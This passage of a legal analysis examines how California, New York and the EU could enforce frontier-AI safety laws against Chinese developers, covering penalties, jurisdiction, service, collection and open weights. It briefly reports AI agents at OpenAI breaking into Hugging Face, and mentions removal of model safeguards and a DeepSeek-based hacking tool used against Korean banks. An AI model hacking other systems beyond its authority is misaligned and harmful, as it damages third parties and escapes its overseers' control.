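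California's older Unfair Competition Law could fill part of this gap. It lets the attorney general sue over any unlawful business practice, including a breach of another statute, and lets a court order the business to stop. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact and requires each report no later than the model's release. The attorney general could therefore ask a judge to bar the company from offering its models to Californians until it publishes the reports.

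The older law also carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up if a court counts each customer or each advertisement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson calculated that way. The Shenzhen company would reply that the legislature chose a specific penalty for SB 53 and that the state can't increase it by suing under a different statute.

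New York's RAISE Act allows higher fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in the State Senate's text. Again, only large developers are liable and only the attorney general can sue. If a court treated the four missing documents as one first violation and three later ones, the maximum would be $10 million.

The Shenzhen company also can't lawfully offer its model in New York until it registers, which means filing the disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs.

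The statement must give the company's names, its main address, any offices in New York and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only list holders of 50% or more. Some private Chinese companies may find it harder to disclose their owners than a safety framework.

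The penalty for not registering is small. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs, according to the New York State Senate's codified version. The daily penalties would total $365,000 over a full year. The clause applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably read it as a frontier model from a large developer.

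New York's registration rule doesn't expressly let officials shut down an unregistered service. But the RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, leaves other remedies in place, and New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. Her argument for such an order would be simpler than the California attorney general's because operating without registration is itself illegal in New York. Illinois bars large developers from operating unregistered in almost the same words as New York.

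New York's Department of Financial Services, which runs the register, must publish a list of developers that have filed. It also supervises many banks and insurers. The RAISE Act puts no duty on a developer's customers, but a bank might hesitate to buy from a company missing from its supervisor's list.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than SB 53. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the model's availability in Europe or order its withdrawal. For a developer with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $3 billion, compared with SB 53's fixed maximum of $1 million per violation.

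| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Power over sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | None in the act |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | None in the penalty clause |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | None in the penalty clause |
| RAISE Act, one year unregistered | $365,000 plus unpaid costs | About 0.07%, before costs | Operating is illegal, but the act provides no shutdown order |
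| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

### Whether a California court has power over the company

SB 53 may cover the Shenzhen company without giving a California court power over it. For a court to have that power, called personal jurisdiction, constitutional due process requires that the company has deliberately done business in the state, that the lawsuit arises from or relates to that business, and that it is reasonable to make the company defend itself there. The law firm Baker Botts, in its summary *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), expects California to apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in the state and have sufficient contacts with it.

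The company's best precedent is *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro*, a 2011 US Supreme Court case. An English manufacturer sold metal-shearing machines through an independent distributor in Ohio, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. At most four of the machines had reached New Jersey. The court held that the state had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer wanted to sell throughout the United States. No opinion won a majority. Justice Stephen Breyer, one of two justices who agreed only with the result, declined to set a rule for companies that sell to the whole world from a website.

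The Shenzhen company sells directly to its customers, without a distributor. It opens accounts for Californians, bills them and answers their software's requests, perhaps thousands of times a day. It could move closer to the English manufacturer's position by selling only through an independent American reseller, but it would give up some revenue and control.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) helps the state. Ford admitted doing substantial business in Montana and Minnesota, but argued that it had designed, built and first sold the cars in question elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. It held that a claim can relate to a company's business in a state even if that business didn't cause the harm.

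This affects which violations California should sue over. A missing transparency report for a model that Californians pay to use is closely related to sales in the state. Assessments of how engineers in Shenzhen use an unreleased model have much less to do with those sales. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a drug company's large sales in California didn't let people from other states sue it there over drugs they had bought and taken elsewhere. The Shenzhen company could cite that decision against any claim unrelated to its California customers.

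*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) is the most useful recent ruling for the state. Shopify, a Canadian company, processes payments for online shops. A Californian who bought clothes on his phone alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on it and collected his data without consent. Shopify argued that it treated buyers the same everywhere and hadn't singled out California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Shopify ten to one, holding that a company that knowingly deals with a device in California can be acting towards California even if it does the same in every other state. The Shenzhen company would find it hard to deny knowing where its customers are if it has their billing addresses.

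The Ninth Circuit's rulings on due process don't bind California's own courts, where the attorney general would probably sue. But two California Supreme Court decisions support the same conclusion for a company that sells subscriptions. In *Snowney v. Harrah's Entertainment* (2005), the court allowed a suit against Nevada hotels that advertised to Californians and took their bookings through a website. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), it refused jurisdiction over a man who had helped publish DVD-decoding software on a website while he was a student in Indiana. The site sold nothing, and there was no evidence that any Californian had downloaded the software from it.

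A developer that only posts a model's weights can compare itself to the student. It may not know who downloads the file or where they live, and it earns nothing directly from them. The comparison is weaker if the developer also sells API access to the same model in California.

The company could still argue that defending itself in California would be unreasonable. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that argument from a Japanese manufacturer, but the remaining dispute was between two foreign companies and California had little interest in it. California's interest would be stronger here because the state is suing to enforce its own law. The attorney general would probably win on jurisdiction if the company sold directly to a substantial number of Californians. Whether the Constitution lets California apply its law to the company's conduct in China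 is a separate issue.

### Delivering the lawsuit and getting evidence

The state must formally notify the company of the lawsuit, a step called service. If the company had a subsidiary or agent in the United States, the state might be able to serve the papers there. None of the three laws requires a foreign developer to appoint an agent to receive lawsuit papers, and New York's three contacts are for inquiries. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe before they offer a model there.

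China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on sending court documents abroad. China objects to service by post, so California must have the papers translated into Chinese and send them to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery. The process often takes many months.

The Chinese authorities might also refuse to deliver the papers. The treaty covers "civil or commercial matters", and Chinese officials could treat a fine payable to an American state as neither. They can also refuse a request that they think would infringe China's sovereignty or security. If the state sends the papers properly and receives no certificate of delivery after at least six months of reasonable effort, the treaty lets an American judge enter judgment anyway. An outright refusal would leave the state in a harder position, because the six-month rule applies only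 when no certificate of any kind arrives.

Evidence is another obstacle. Whether the law covers the company depends on how much computing the company used in training, and those records are in China. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so the company might break Chinese law by answering a California subpoena. The problem largely disappears if the company doesn't appear, because a California court treats properly pleaded facts as admitted when a defendant defaults. The state may therefore find it easier to win against a company that ignores the case than against one that contests the computing figures.

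### Collecting the money

A judgment for $4 million is of little use if the company's assets are all in China, because courts have traditionally refused to enforce another government's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments in private disputes. In 2017, for example, a court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment over a fraudulent share sale. But a fine payable to the State of California is a government penalty, and California's own statute on foreign judgments likewise excludes fines and other penalties.

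The rule may make penalties hard to collect even inside the United States. States must generally enforce each other's judgments, but the Supreme Court has long treated penalties as an exception. *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888) involved a Louisiana insurer that did business in Wisconsin without filing the reports state law required. Wisconsin had won a judgment for the penalties in its own courts, and the Supreme Court refused to help it collect. A developer that files no reports would be in a similar position. A modern court might see a civil penalty differently, but California can't assume it could collect one from an account in Delaware.

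California could most easily collect money that passes through the state. When a Californian pays by card, a payment processor may hold the funds for a few days before sending them to the developer. With a judgment, the state could demand that a processor in California hand over what it owes the developer. It could demand the same of Apple or Google if the developer sold subscriptions through their app stores.

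The company could respond by withdrawing its balances often and moving its billing to a processor in Singapore or Hong Kong. The state might then collect only a few days' receipts. But losing American payment services would make it harder to sell to businesses, and that could worry the company more than the fine.

European regulators have had a similar problem with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year for not complying with the first decision. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview called the decision unenforceable and said it had no customers in the EU, which would mean it had no European sales to lose. The Shenzhen company does have customers in California, which gives the state more leverage, but only if a court order can interrupt those sales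 or the payments for them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's law was the only one of the three in force during 2026, and no fine under it is publicly known. The state's main case against a frontier developer concerns OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

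California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). He also alleges that it stonewalled state investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

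The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the suit without mentioning SB 53, so the suit can't yet count as the first enforcement of that act. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could also fit SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. A claim that it failed to report the break-in would be harder to make, because most of the act's reportable incidents require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A public nuisance claim has no such threshold, and a court that finds a nuisance can order the company to end it.

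Because OpenAI is a local company, Bonta could serve the subpoena without asking a foreign ministry. Even so, his office complains of obstruction.

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027. Its new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration site on 10 November, according to a Taiwanese news report (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 researchers from around the state, will help the office review developers' frameworks. The Taiwanese report also says that New York may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to give details.

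New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. The unit will also handle data privacy, digital scams and online safety (James, 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*). A case against a foreign developer with no New York office would compete with all of this work for the unit's time. Illinois's law also takes effect in January, so Illinois has had nothing to enforce yet.

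### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits sued American AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November, four days before Bonta did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names seven legal entities from five groups: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It names no foreign developer. The plaintiffs are asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

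The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's opening describes cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings of disaster, but does not allege missing frameworks or late reports. According to ABC News, the plaintiffs claim that the companies endangered public health and interfered with the use of property such as computer systems, which closely follows California's definition of a nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law lets the plaintiffs sue over conduct that another law forbids.

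Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but these plaintiffs aren't asking for one. They do have to show that they lost money or property, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

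The plaintiffs' obvious reason for suing American developers is that the incidents described at the start of the complaint involved American models. Suing a Chinese developer would also have meant months of delay in serving the complaint, and any order might have been impossible to enforce. If the plaintiffs won, the court could stop new models from five American groups while Chinese competitors continued to sell theirs in California. The suit could therefore change the law for American developers, but it won't test the state's power over Chinese ones.

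### A case that would settle the question

The most useful test case on jurisdiction would be against a foreign developer that admits it exceeds both thresholds, sells directly to Californians and has no staff or property in the United States. If the developer disputed how much computing power it had used, the case might end without a ruling on jurisdiction. The attorney general would sue over a missing transparency report for a model on sale in California, because that claim is most closely connected to the developer's customers there.

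The company would also have to appear for the case to set a precedent, because a default judgment would not set one. California lets a defendant contest jurisdiction at the start without accepting the court's authority, and an appeals court's published ruling on that objection would guide later cases. After a default judgment, the company could still challenge the court's jurisdiction when the state tried to collect.

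A California win on jurisdiction would not prove the market-access theory, because the developer might still refuse to pay, move its billing abroad and keep its Californian customers. The theory would have much stronger support if the developer published its reports because a court was about to cut off those customers or their payments.

New York's public list of registered developers may provide some evidence sooner. The fine for not registering is only $1,000 a day, and New York would struggle to collect it in China. If a Chinese company with no American office registered anyway, its customers in New York would be a much more likely reason than the fine.

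## What market access means when a model can be downloaded

A carmaker has to bring each car it sells in California into the state, so if California bars the car, Californians go without it and the carmaker loses sales. Shutting out the developer of an open-weight model may have neither effect. The developer uploads the weights once, and other people copy them, often without paying it anything. Those copies would keep running in California, and a developer that earned nothing from them would lose no revenue.

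### Four routes from a Chinese developer to a Californian

A company in Los Angeles can buy access to a Chinese open-weight model from the developer or from an American company that runs the model on its own servers. It can also download the weights itself, or buy a product that someone else built on them.

| Route | Who earns money | Whom a state could act against | Who owes duties under SB 53 if the original model exceeds the compute threshold |
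|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or paid API | Developer, less any app store commission | Developer, app stores, payment companies | Developer |
| American cloud or inference company | Host; the developer only if its licence requires payment | Host | Developer; perhaps also a host that trains frontier models of its own |
| Download from a repository | Usually nobody | Repository | Developer |
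| Product built on a fine-tuned copy | Seller of the product | Seller | Developer; the seller only if its own training is large enough |

Buying a model from its developer is most like importing a car, because the developer loses money if the state cuts off its customers or their payments.

An American company that hosts the model charges for its output and, if the licence allows free commercial use, keeps everything its customers pay. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 instead requires commercial hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reports by Bloomberg and Reuters. Moonshot was also discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026. Such deals would give California a new way to collect a fine, because a cloud company that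 owed Moonshot $30 million would be much easier to reach than Moonshot's bank in Beijing.

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known repository of downloadable models. It earns money from subscriptions and computing services, not from each download. A state might make the company remove a model, but users could get the same files from ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba, or from anyone who had kept a copy.

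Customers of a finished product may not know that it contains a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated three American companies that use such models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Customers pay the American company, and the model's licence determines whether the Chinese developer gets a share.

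### When a host or a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer

SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained a model, so a company that only hosts one does not become a frontier developer, no matter how much computing power it uses to serve customers.

The answer may be different for a host that also trains frontier models. AGORA's copy of the act requires a transparency report whenever "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", and the definition of "deploy" does not say that the developer must have made the model. Google is already a frontier developer because of its own models. If it began hosting a future version of Moonshot's Kimi model above the compute threshold, the act, read literally, would require Google to publish a report on that model. A start-up that hosted the same model but trained none itself would not have to publish one.

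Google would have good counterarguments. The framework only has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the duty to report incidents also applies only to a developer's own models. Google could also argue that the model was no longer new if Moonshot had released it first.

A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on its own data. It clearly becomes a frontier developer if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, but few fine-tuners come near that. Training K3 on another billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/160,000 of the threshold.

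The act is less clear when two companies reach the threshold together. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and an American company then modifies it using another 2 × 10^25. The definition of a frontier model includes computing used for both the original training run and later modifications, so the modified model appears to qualify, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", and neither company has reached the threshold alone. On that reading, Californians could be using a frontier model for which no company has duties as a frontier developer.

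California could reply that the second definition refers back to the first, so the American company should count the Chinese developer's operations as its own. This reading would close the gap, but make a company's duties depend on a figure the Chinese developer might never have published. The narrower reading fits the wording better, since the American company did not use the other developer's computing power.

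According to a California State Assembly analysis, the vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Either rule would make it easier to tell who is responsible, though ordinary fine-tuning would fall far below both thresholds.

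The original developer's duty to report incidents is also harder to carry out once other people run its model. Moonshot can look for signs of an attack in its own API records, but it can't see what a customer does with a downloaded copy. An American host might notice an attack first. It has no duty to report it, but it could use the form that Cal OES provides for members of the public.

### How much Americans use Chinese models

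The most recent figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes software requests to many companies' models. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine models was Chinese.

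Those totals cover customers worldwide. American companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, about three times the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business, because the service attracts developers who compare prices and switch models easily. Its data exclude requests sent directly to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as use through cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. A company may also use a cheap model for a large volume of routine work and pay an American developer more for fewer, harder tasks. Yicai Global reports that Chinese developers have struggled to turn their lead in traffic into revenue.

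Download counts cover some of the use that OpenRouter misses. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks selected open models on Hugging Face and puts cumulative downloads of Chinese models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for almost a billion of the Chinese downloads. These are worldwide figures, and one automated system can download the same model many times. Small models make up most of the raw counts, so many of the downloads are of models far below SB 53's threshold.

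*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures use in research papers on language models. Among papers that relied on a single model family, Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone nearly half. Google's open-weight Gemma appeared in 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7%.

None of these sources gives a figure for California or for the share of American companies that use any Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that use was already widespread but much of it was hard to track. Together, the figures make it likely that American software developers use Chinese models for a substantial share of their routine AI work, but they don't show that Chinese developers earn much from it.

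### What a developer would lose

Moonshot now earns enough abroad to care about losing customers there. According to 杨's summary, its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026, up from $300 million in June, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. At the August rate, the last five months of 2026 would bring in about $420 million, so its revenue for the year could exceed SB 53's $500 million threshold. According to *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, API sales made up more than 70% of revenue before K3's release, and the number of paying users overseas had grown by 400%.

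Moonshot's revenue from California is not public. If Americans supplied 30% of $1 billion in annual revenue, and Californians one eighth of that, the company would earn about $38 million a year from the state. A safety framework and a few transparency reports would cost much less, so Moonshot would have good reason to comply if it expected to lose those sales otherwise.

The loss might be smaller than $38 million. If Moonshot left California, its customers could move to an American company that hosted the same weights. If that company charged the same prices and gave Moonshot 30% of the revenue, Moonshot would still receive about $11 million, and it would no longer pay for the chips that served those customers. A carmaker shut out of California has no comparable way to keep earning there.

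Other developers depend on the American market in different ways. DeepSeek publishes its weights and charges very little for its API, a strategy that 李 says brings it much influence but little revenue. If it lost the American market, it would lose less money than its share of OpenRouter's traffic suggests. Zhipu earned 724 million yuan (about $100 million) in 2025, 74% of it from installing models on customers' own systems. MiniMax earned $79 million, two-thirds of it from consumer products such as Talkie, a role-playing app for overseas users. Losing access to American app stores would therefore hurt MiniMax more than Zhipu.

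Alibaba sells hosted Qwen models through its cloud business, and its free models can attract customers to that service. Its earnings from Qwen abroad are not public. Alibaba opened a data centre in Silicon Valley in 2015, so California may find it easier to reach Alibaba's property than Moonshot's.

### Bans on devices, purchases and apps

Governments in the United States have excluded some Chinese AI products, mostly from their own systems. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The states worried about espionage and personal data, because DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China. A copy of the weights on a state's own server doesn't send anything to DeepSeek, so a ban on the app doesn't necessarily cover it.

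A federal order from the Department of Homeland Security goes further, telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July 2026, though the government published it only in October. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so a supplier can't avoid it by putting its own name on the model. Agencies can request exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

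Representative John Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend the exclusion to all models from countries the government classes as foreign adversaries, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The House investigation he co-led also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It proposed an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. Without this list, an agency may be unable to tell that a supplier's chatbot started as a DeepSeek model.

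These measures exclude products, but they give developers no reason to follow SB 53. Even if DeepSeek published an excellent safety framework, the federal order would still apply. To use market access as leverage, a state must set a condition that the developer can meet. For example, it could refuse to buy AI products unless the developer of the underlying frontier model had published the required reports. A developer that didn't publish them could lose sales to the state, including sales through American suppliers, but the rule wouldn't affect private customers.

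App stores reach those private customers. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in January 2025 after Italy's data protection authority questioned the company. That month, a federal law exposed American app stores and hosting companies to penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing TikTok while its Chinese parent owned it. Apple and Google removed the app for almost four weeks, although Congress had no power over the parent company's offices in Beijing. Pressure on app stores would also work on Kimi's or DeepSeek's app, but it wouldn't affect a model that an American company runs on its own servers.

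Restrictions on official use of a model cannot stop an attacker who has no intention of following them. Three South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. In autumn 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Duties on American intermediaries

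A state that can't reach a developer in China could instead regulate the American companies that supply the developer's model. Product law has long worked this way. In California, for example, an injured buyer can sue the shop or the distributor as well as the manufacturer. The companies that host the model have offices, bank accounts and customers in the United States, and there are far fewer of them than users.

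This approach is more practical for large models, because most people can't run them at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most companies that want to use K3 will therefore rent access from a host, so a rule for hosts would cover much of its commercial use.

A host couldn't perform all of the developer's duties. It could test the model, publish the results, watch for misuse and report incidents. But it couldn't write the developer's framework, because it wouldn't know how engineers in Beijing protected unreleased weights or what risks they had found inside the company.

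The state could instead forbid hosts from offering a frontier model until its developer has published the required documents. This would restore some of the leverage that open weights remove, because a developer that ignored the law would lose its share of the hosts' revenue. The rule would work better on Moonshot, if the revenue-sharing deals go ahead, than on a developer that lets hosts use its models for free.

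The European Commission's guidelines take a third approach. If a developer clearly excludes Europe from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe counts as the model's provider. This makes a company within the regulator's reach responsible for the model. But a small software company may take on duties it can't fulfil.

The main objection is that none of these rules recalls copies people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies adapt and rename models, and that replacing one can take months. It also reports that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough for anyone to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which is unusually good at hacking. A criminal who has the weights will not rent access to the model from a host that checks its customers.

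But ordinary businesses do move to new versions quickly. In OpenRouter's November figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 65 trillion tokens in a week, and the earlier V4.1-Flash handled 15 trillion. If "1017" means 17 October, most of that traffic moved within about five weeks. A rule for hosts can make a developer's next model less profitable, which gives the state some influence over the developer's future conduct. It can't remove models that are already released, so it provides very little protection against people who misuse them.

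Open research could also suffer. If Hugging Face faced penalties for listing the wrong model, it might remove any model whose origin it couldn't verify, and researchers would lose the Chinese models that many of them depend on. Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the federal government to oppose limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in publicising the letter, but the start-ups also have a real interest in cheap models.

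This objection is strong against a ban on all Chinese models but much weaker against a duty limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the small Qwen models that dominate downloads would remain available. Chinese open-weight models were probably all below that threshold in mid-2026, so such a duty would have barely affected researchers at the time, but it would also have achieved almost nothing.

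### When developers keep their best models closed

Some Chinese developers are withholding the weights of their best models, which makes these developers easier to exclude from a market. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It also withheld Qwen3-Max's weights in 2025, while continuing to publish smaller Qwen models.

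Californians can use a closed Alibaba model only through Alibaba or a company it has authorised. If the state cut off those channels, American hosts would have no legal copy to offer, and Alibaba would lose the revenue. So if SB 53 covered Alibaba, California could use market access as leverage much as it does with cars, except that dissatisfied customers could switch to an open-weight model that is almost as good.

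Even developers that publish their weights may control access for a while first. Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. For a covered model, the transparency report would have been due at launch, while customers still depended on Moonshot for access. A state's market would have given it the most leverage during those ten days, though a court case would take far longer.

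China's government could remove that leverage. The House investigation cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. A developer that couldn't sell its best model abroad would have no Californian customers for that model, and so no commercial reason to publish a report for California.

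## What the Constitution allows without an act of Congress

Even if Congress never displaces SB 53, a developer can ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional. A developer based outside California would probably rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and the Supreme Court infers from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not acted. Foreign companies can add arguments about foreign trade and foreign policy. But free speech arguments have worked better against recent state technology laws, and companies based in California can make them too.

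### Discrimination and excessive burdens

Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. In *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on waste from other states because the state's own waste could still go into the same landfills. SB 53 makes no such distinction. A developer in Texas must produce the same documents as one in San Francisco, and most of the companies that bear the cost are Californian.

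In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) warn that heavy rules can protect a state's large companies from challengers elsewhere. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They acknowledge that few recent AI bills openly discriminate. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to place most of its duties on large companies.

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The grower packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a plant in Arizona for about $200,000. The Supreme Court asked whether the burden on interstate commerce was "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". It ruled for the grower because Arizona's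 wish for a better reputation did not justify the cost of a new plant.

### The pork case

In 2018 California's voters passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in California if the farmer kept the breeding pig in a space too small for it to lie down, stand up or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and almost all of it comes from outside the state, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns lived in other states.

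In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023, two farm groups challenged California's Proposition 12. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers, but they asked the Court for a nearly automatic ban on state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states.

All nine justices rejected the proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases behind it had involved states favouring their own people, for example by tying a company's local prices to its prices elsewhere. He also pointed out that the rule would have cast doubt on many ordinary state laws, such as those on income tax and libel, because they affect behaviour in other states.

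The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test:

| Justices | Did the farm groups describe a substantial burden? | Can judges weigh such a burden against the law's benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return it to the appeals court |

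Five justices thought the burden could be substantial, and six thought judges could weigh it. Only four held both views, so the farm groups lost five to four. Perault and Ramaswamy report that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did. They also write that Chief Justice John Roberts's group would have struck the law down, when it would only have let the case continue.

Critics of state regulation acknowledge that *Ross* made it harder to challenge state laws that have economic effects in other states. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes "a significant retreat" by the courts from policing these laws. Partly because *Ross* narrowed the existing doctrine, the Cato Institute (2026) proposes a different one based on a 1925 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, though courts are not obliged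 to adopt it.

### Weighing SB 53's costs

*Ross* gives the market-access theory legal support because the Supreme Court let California set a condition for selling pork there, even though the condition changed farming in other states. A developer that sells in California would therefore need to show that SB 53's burden is clearly excessive.

It would be difficult to show that SB 53 places a comparable burden on interstate commerce. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, Roberts considered evidence that Proposition 12 would raise costs by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. If compliance cost eight companies $5 million each a year, which is probably too high because most of them already published the required documents, the total would be $40 million a year. A judge would weigh that cost against any help the law gives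 in preventing a catastrophe.

Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that procedural rules produce much safety. They wrote in September 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law, about a California bill on automated decisions, Colorado's AI Act and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act. They objected mainly to the cost to start-ups, most of which are well below SB 53's thresholds. They also feared that a rule in the RAISE Act would block the release of some open-source models, but the 2026 amendments removed that rule.

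Another of their arguments does apply to SB 53. The pork producers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. A developer can't divide its framework by state or keep a downloadable model out of California, and its disclosures will describe decisions people made elsewhere. A duty that is harder to confine to California gives the state more influence over distant developers and strengthens the argument that California is regulating the whole country.

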